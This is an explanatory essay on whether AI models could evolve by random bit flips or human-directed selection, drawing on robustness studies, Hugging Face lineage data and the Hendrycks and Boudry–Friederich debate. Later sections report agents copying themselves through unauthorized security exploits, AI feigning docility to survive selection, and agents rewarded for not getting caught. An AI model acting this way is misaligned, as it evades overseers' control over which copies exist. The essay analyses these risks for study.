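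Yudkowsky puts DNA's error rate at about one in 100 million letters per generation. At that rate, copying a 16 GB model would flip about 1,280 bits, ten times the number that reduced Llama-3.1-8B to guessing. A model stored in this format can't tolerate the error rate that living things do.

Whole-number formats tolerate bit flips much better. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped three in every 10,000 bits, or about 200,000 per trial, in the main weights of a 125-million-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight. Only 26 of 500 trials ended in severe damage, and in most the model stayed close to normal. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected errors into models' calculations instead of their weights and also found that models using rounded whole numbers recovered best and those using bfloat16 worst. So a population of 8-bit models could survive enough bit flips to vary, but ordinary copying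 produces far fewer.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware faults in an NVIDIA AI chip. Fewer than 40% of the silent bit-flip events changed just one bit, so tests that flip bits independently are only a rough guide to real faults.

### Changes people make on purpose

A single deliberate change, such as fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights to 4 bits, can alter far more weights than all the accidents above. But neither fine-tuning nor rounding is random in the way a mutation is. Fine-tuning follows gradients, and rounding the same model with the same software and settings normally produces the same file.

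Rounding errors also have little chance to build up. Rounding a model again to the same set of allowed values changes nothing, and developers seldom build on rounded models. For example, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows the family tree of an IBM model, Granite 3.1, with 18 direct descendants. Two of the five fine-tuned descendants have descendants of their own, but none of the 13 rounded ones do.

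Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Some family trees there are nearly 40 generations deep. Merged models, which have two or more parents, are much rarer than models with one.

### What the family trees show

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the descriptions attached to each model, including its licence, languages, task and software. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than random pairs, so these traits are partly heritable. They also change quickly. About 15% of models had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task.

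The changes are strongly directed. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounts for the direction of 84% of licence changes, and the figure for tasks is 95%. If licence changes were random, a change from A to B would be about as common as the reverse. Licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive, even where this may break the parent model's terms. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same terms. When models derived from Gemma change licence, the new one is most often one of two licences that contain no such restrictions.

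Descriptions also shift from many languages to English alone, and a fine-tuned model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's. Around 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

Sibling models, those fine-tuned from the same parent, resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two siblings differ by two sets of changes and a child differs from its parent by only one. For a single trait, siblings can be more alike only if more than half of a parent's children change it, many of them in the same way. Licences and tasks don't change often enough, on average, to produce this pattern. The resemblance may arise partly because hobbyists use the same few fine-tuning programs, which fill in the same labels automatically.

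The study relies on descriptions from the people who upload the models, who may leave out or misreport a model's parent, and it doesn't measure the weights. A fine-tuned model could have nearly the same weights as its parent despite a new licence, or behave very differently despite an identical description. The study is good evidence that people make fast, directed changes to models, but it can't show whether the models' values are drifting too.

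### What decides which copies spread

How strongly selection acts depends on how closely a trait is related to the number of copies made. Yudkowsky uses an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of z = cov(w, z)

Here z is any inherited trait and w is relative fitness, meaning the number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the correlation between w and z multiplied by their standard deviations. If all copies are identical, z has a standard deviation of zero, so competition between them does not change z.

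Suppose copies of a model varied in how readily they comply with harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in Kaya's randomly altered models. If relative fitness had a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1 with compliance, average compliance would rise by 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1 points per generation. Nobody seems to have measured the standard deviation of fitness or its correlation with compliance for real models.

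On a public site, a model's fitness depends on what people can see and what they need. They choose by publisher, price, licence, benchmark scores and whether the model fits on their computer. A random change that affects none of these gives them no reason to prefer one copy over another. Download counts aren't a simple measure of fitness either. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants.

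Companies that run models as online services select even less among individual copies. They load many servers from the same file and replace all the copies when a new version comes out. Customers choose between versions, and engineers reload a server whose copy has gone wrong. A slightly better copy that arose by accident on one server would disappear at the next update, unless somebody noticed it and saved its weights.

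### How much a gain would cost

Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategy tested 3,000 mutated copies to raise Qwen3-4B's Countdown score by 55 points. In an unattended population, nobody would average the mutations, so each would have to be accepted or rejected on its own. By the earlier estimate, that takes about 2.5 times as many tries, or 7,500, even if scoring were perfectly accurate. About 27% of those tries would succeed, so the same gain would take roughly 2,000 successful mutations, each building on the last and adding about 0.027 points.

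Such small gains are very hard to detect. If one answer in a hundred differs between a copy and its parent, a gain of 0.027 points is as large as the sampling error on a test of about 140,000 problems. Running a test of that size on all 7,500 tries would take about a billion answers. The evolution strategy would have needed 600,000 if each copy attempted 200 problems, as in Qiu and colleagues' runs. GRPO achieved almost the same gain with 27% of the evolution strategy's computation. By these rough figures, selecting one mutation at a time would take about 6,000 times as much computation as gradient-based training. Selection on shorter tests would make some progress, but it would keep many useless changes.

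A population in everyday use gets its evaluations free, because people test the copies by using them. Its main constraint is the number of generations. In a large population, an advantageous mutation takes about

2 ln N / s

generations to spread through N individuals, where s is its relative advantage. Yudkowsky's example of a 3% advantage that takes 768 generations corresponds to a population of 100,000. If the 2,000 improvements each had a 3% advantage and spread one after another, they would need 1.5 million generations. A gain of 0.027 points on arithmetic puzzles would almost certainly give a much smaller advantage, so even that is optimistic. For a mutation to spread this widely within 40 generations, the depth of the longest family trees on Hugging Face, its advantage would have to be nearly 60%.

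Mutations would also be scarce. At CERN's error rate and without any checksums, about 90 million copies would include 7,500 damaged ones. That many copies of popular models could well exist, but most of the damaged ones would probably not work.

### The case that selection will shape AI anyway

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He argues that AI systems will vary because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different purposes. New systems will resemble old ones because developers copy, modify and imitate what works, and reuse designs and data even when they train from scratch. Some systems will be more widely adopted than others. This argument doesn't depend on random changes to weights.

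Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one hypothetical example, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second group's agents have more options, so those companies tend to win business, and competitors copy them. As companies hand more decisions to AI to stay competitive, people lose the ability to correct the trend.

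A common objection is that software can't evolve because it is copied exactly. This is a strong argument against evolution by copying errors, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's argument, in which people supply the variation.

Yudkowsky's essay, published 16 years before Hendrycks's paper, contains the better objection that competition among things that replicate isn't enough to build complex adaptations. That also requires substantial variation in traits and in reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate inheritance over many generations, and frequent replacement of much of the population. Companies compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but people design their complex features, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information about which designs work.

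Picking one model out of 1.86 million provides at most 21 bits of information, while a trained model contains billions. Selection among published models therefore can't explain how they acquired their abilities. But 21 bits is more than enough to choose between a cautious model and a reckless one if developers have already built both.

A reader made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. If a self-copying machine lost the circuit that makes it stop copying, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Evolution wouldn't have to build the dangerous ability, because the machine already had it. This is the strongest case for worrying about rare random changes, although it requires systems that can already copy themselves and a mutation that breaks that circuit while leaving everything else working.

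### Breeding or going wild

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reject the conclusion that these systems will become selfish. They point out that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether mutations would be copying errors or deliberate changes. They think it matters even more who does the selecting. Dog breeders, for example, made many dogs gentle and obedient by removing aggressive animals. As long as people control which AI systems get copied, the outcome depends on what those people want.

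Boudry and Friederich don't equate this with safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They also consider whether an AI system could pretend to be docile to survive selection. They reply that a system that does this to preserve itself is already selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish. To count as evolution, the deception would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They acknowledge that a deceptive system would be no less dangerous because natural selection wasn't the cause.

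The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers expect such systems to pass on what they learn and to improve by design, without depending on useful random mutations. They recommend that people keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

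Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it is further away than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. They answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Breeders could then copy the model, along with its fault, millions of times.

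Müller and colleagues also argue that the ecosystem scenario may be close, because AI agents in tests have already copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws without authorization. But self-copying alone doesn't produce evolution, because an agent that copies its own file makes an exact copy. Variation would appear if the agents also fine-tuned their copies, edited their own weights or changed their instructions and tools.

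Those changes would again be mostly directed and could spread faster than random ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with "agent-directed" evolution, in which a system influences how fast it improves. It warns that if an objective is mistaken, more capable systems may reach the behaviour it rewards sooner, without correcting the mistake. So the near absence of random mutation gives only limited reassurance about models' values.

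Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether a system in use has become able to evolve, with measurable thresholds for when controls should apply. For weights, useful measurements would include how often a copy differs from its parent, how much of the difference survives further copying, and whether the altered copies spread faster. Checksums would make the first measurement easy. The other two would require tracking copies after release, which is hard once people can download a model and run it privately.
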